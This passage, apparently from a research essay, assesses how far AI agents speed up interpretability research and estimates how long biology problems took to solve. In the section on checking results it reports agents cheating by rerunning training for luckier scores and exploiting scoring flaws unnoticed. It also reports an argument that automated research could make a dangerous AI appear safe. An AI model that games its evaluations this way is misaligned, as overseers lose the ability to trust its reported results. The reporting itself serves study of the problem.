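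A test in political science gave a similar result. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. This suggests that AI may soon save interpretability researchers much of the time they spend planning and running experiments, but that people will still have to notice when the whole field is asking the wrong question.

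### AI agents that explain circuits

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) also tested agents on interpretability itself, using 84 of the small networks with known answers that Gupta and colleagues had built. They told an agent which parts belonged to the circuit and asked it to work out what each part did. The agent observed a part, proposed a hypothesis, intervened to test it, and started again if the test failed.

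With the best model for each measure, the agents described the network's overall task correctly in 83 percent of cases and assigned 79 percent of parts to the correct category out of five. They did worse at explaining in words exactly what a part did, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually proposed reasonable hypotheses but often failed to test them properly. For instance, only 52 percent of the GPT-5.4 agent's attempts to run code succeeded. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes.

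*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found that letting an agent run more experiments did not reliably help. The agent made about 14 requests to its tools for each part of a circuit, choosing new experiments as it went. Its explanations matched those of human experts about as well as explanations from the same model answering once from a fixed set of results.

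The comparison with experts was also flawed, because the agent's model had apparently memorized at least one of the published circuits and some of the experts' answers were doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous word or piece of a word, but that was where it attended most strongly in only 42 percent of 150 examples. An agent that disagreed with the published explanation might therefore have been right.

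Existing interpretability tools may not help agents much either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that tools for reading a model's activations have not clearly helped agents that can also study the model's behavior. Agents are still useful for large, repetitive jobs, such as writing the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested. So far, agents have reduced the labor of interpretability more clearly than they have reduced $s$.

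### Checking the results

If AI agents produce explanations faster than people can check them, checking becomes the slow step. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote short papers on 1,601 methods. One person spending half an hour reading each paper would need about 20 weeks of full-time work. Another AI can do some of the checking, but researchers then have to decide how far to trust it.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, usually by an agent that retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. In a case study from *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a researcher who knew the task well did not notice that an agent had spent part of its time exploiting flaws in the scoring. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could lead people to believe a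 dangerous AI is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive them.

A computer can check a formal proof line by line, regardless of how an AI found it. Interpretability researchers have no equivalent way to check an explanation of a large network. The closest substitutes are testing methods on networks whose mechanisms are already known and testing whether an explanation predicts the effects of new interventions. Better tests of these kinds could therefore save more time than faster agents.

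AI systems doing research may also need more supervision than their results on well-defined problems suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the organization's standard for an employee.

### How the choice of cases changes the answer

The formula is only as good as the original times that go into it, and those depend on where one starts and stops counting:

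| Case | Shortest reasonable count | Longest reasonable count |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 1 year, from the signaling atlas to a model that predicts responses | At least 63 years, from Brenner's letter to an explanation of behavior |
| Functions of every gene in a bacterium | At least 10 years, since JCVI's minimal cell | At least 31 years, since the first complete bacterial genome |
| Direction selectivity | 2 years, to a good outline | At least 63 years, to agreement on each mechanism |
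| Genetic code | 5 years, from the experiment with U's | 14 years, from the double helix to the last stop signal |
| Lac operon | 3 years, from the mating experiments to the model | 56 years, from Monod's growth curves to the repressor's structure |

The typical case in the middle column took three years. In the right-hand column, three of the five cases are still unfinished. Without them, the average is 35 years, but this leaves out the problems that have proved hardest. If we pretend that biologists will solve all three today, the average rises to about 45 years, which is still too low.

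Medical researchers often have the same difficulty, because some patients are still alive when a study ends. They handle it by asking, each time a case ends, what share of the cases still under observation it represents. Here, one of five problems ended after 14 years, leaving 80 percent unsolved. By year 56, three problems had been under study long enough to count, and one of them ended. The estimated share still unsolved is therefore

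$$\frac{4}{5}\times\frac{2}{3} \approx 53\%$$

So by the longest counts, more than half of such problems would still be unsolved after 63 years. Five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but depending on how the years are counted, the typical time for these five could be either three years or more than 63.

The cases are also a biased sample. People remember the genetic code because biologists solved it neatly, and writers on AI bring up the worm because biologists haven't finished explaining it. If half of all problems in biology took 5 years and half took 50, but writers making a point about delay were five times as likely to mention a slow one, about 83 percent of their examples would be slow. The cases aren't fully independent either, since researchers studying the worm, the mouse retina and the fly were all waiting for better ways to record from neurons and map them.

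A fairer sample would start with a list written before anyone knew the answers, such as the open questions in a biology textbook from 1970. Historians could agree on what would count as an answer to each question and then trace them all to the present, including those that researchers abandoned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) could serve as such a list for interpretability, and in 2030 someone could count how many of its problems researchers have solved.
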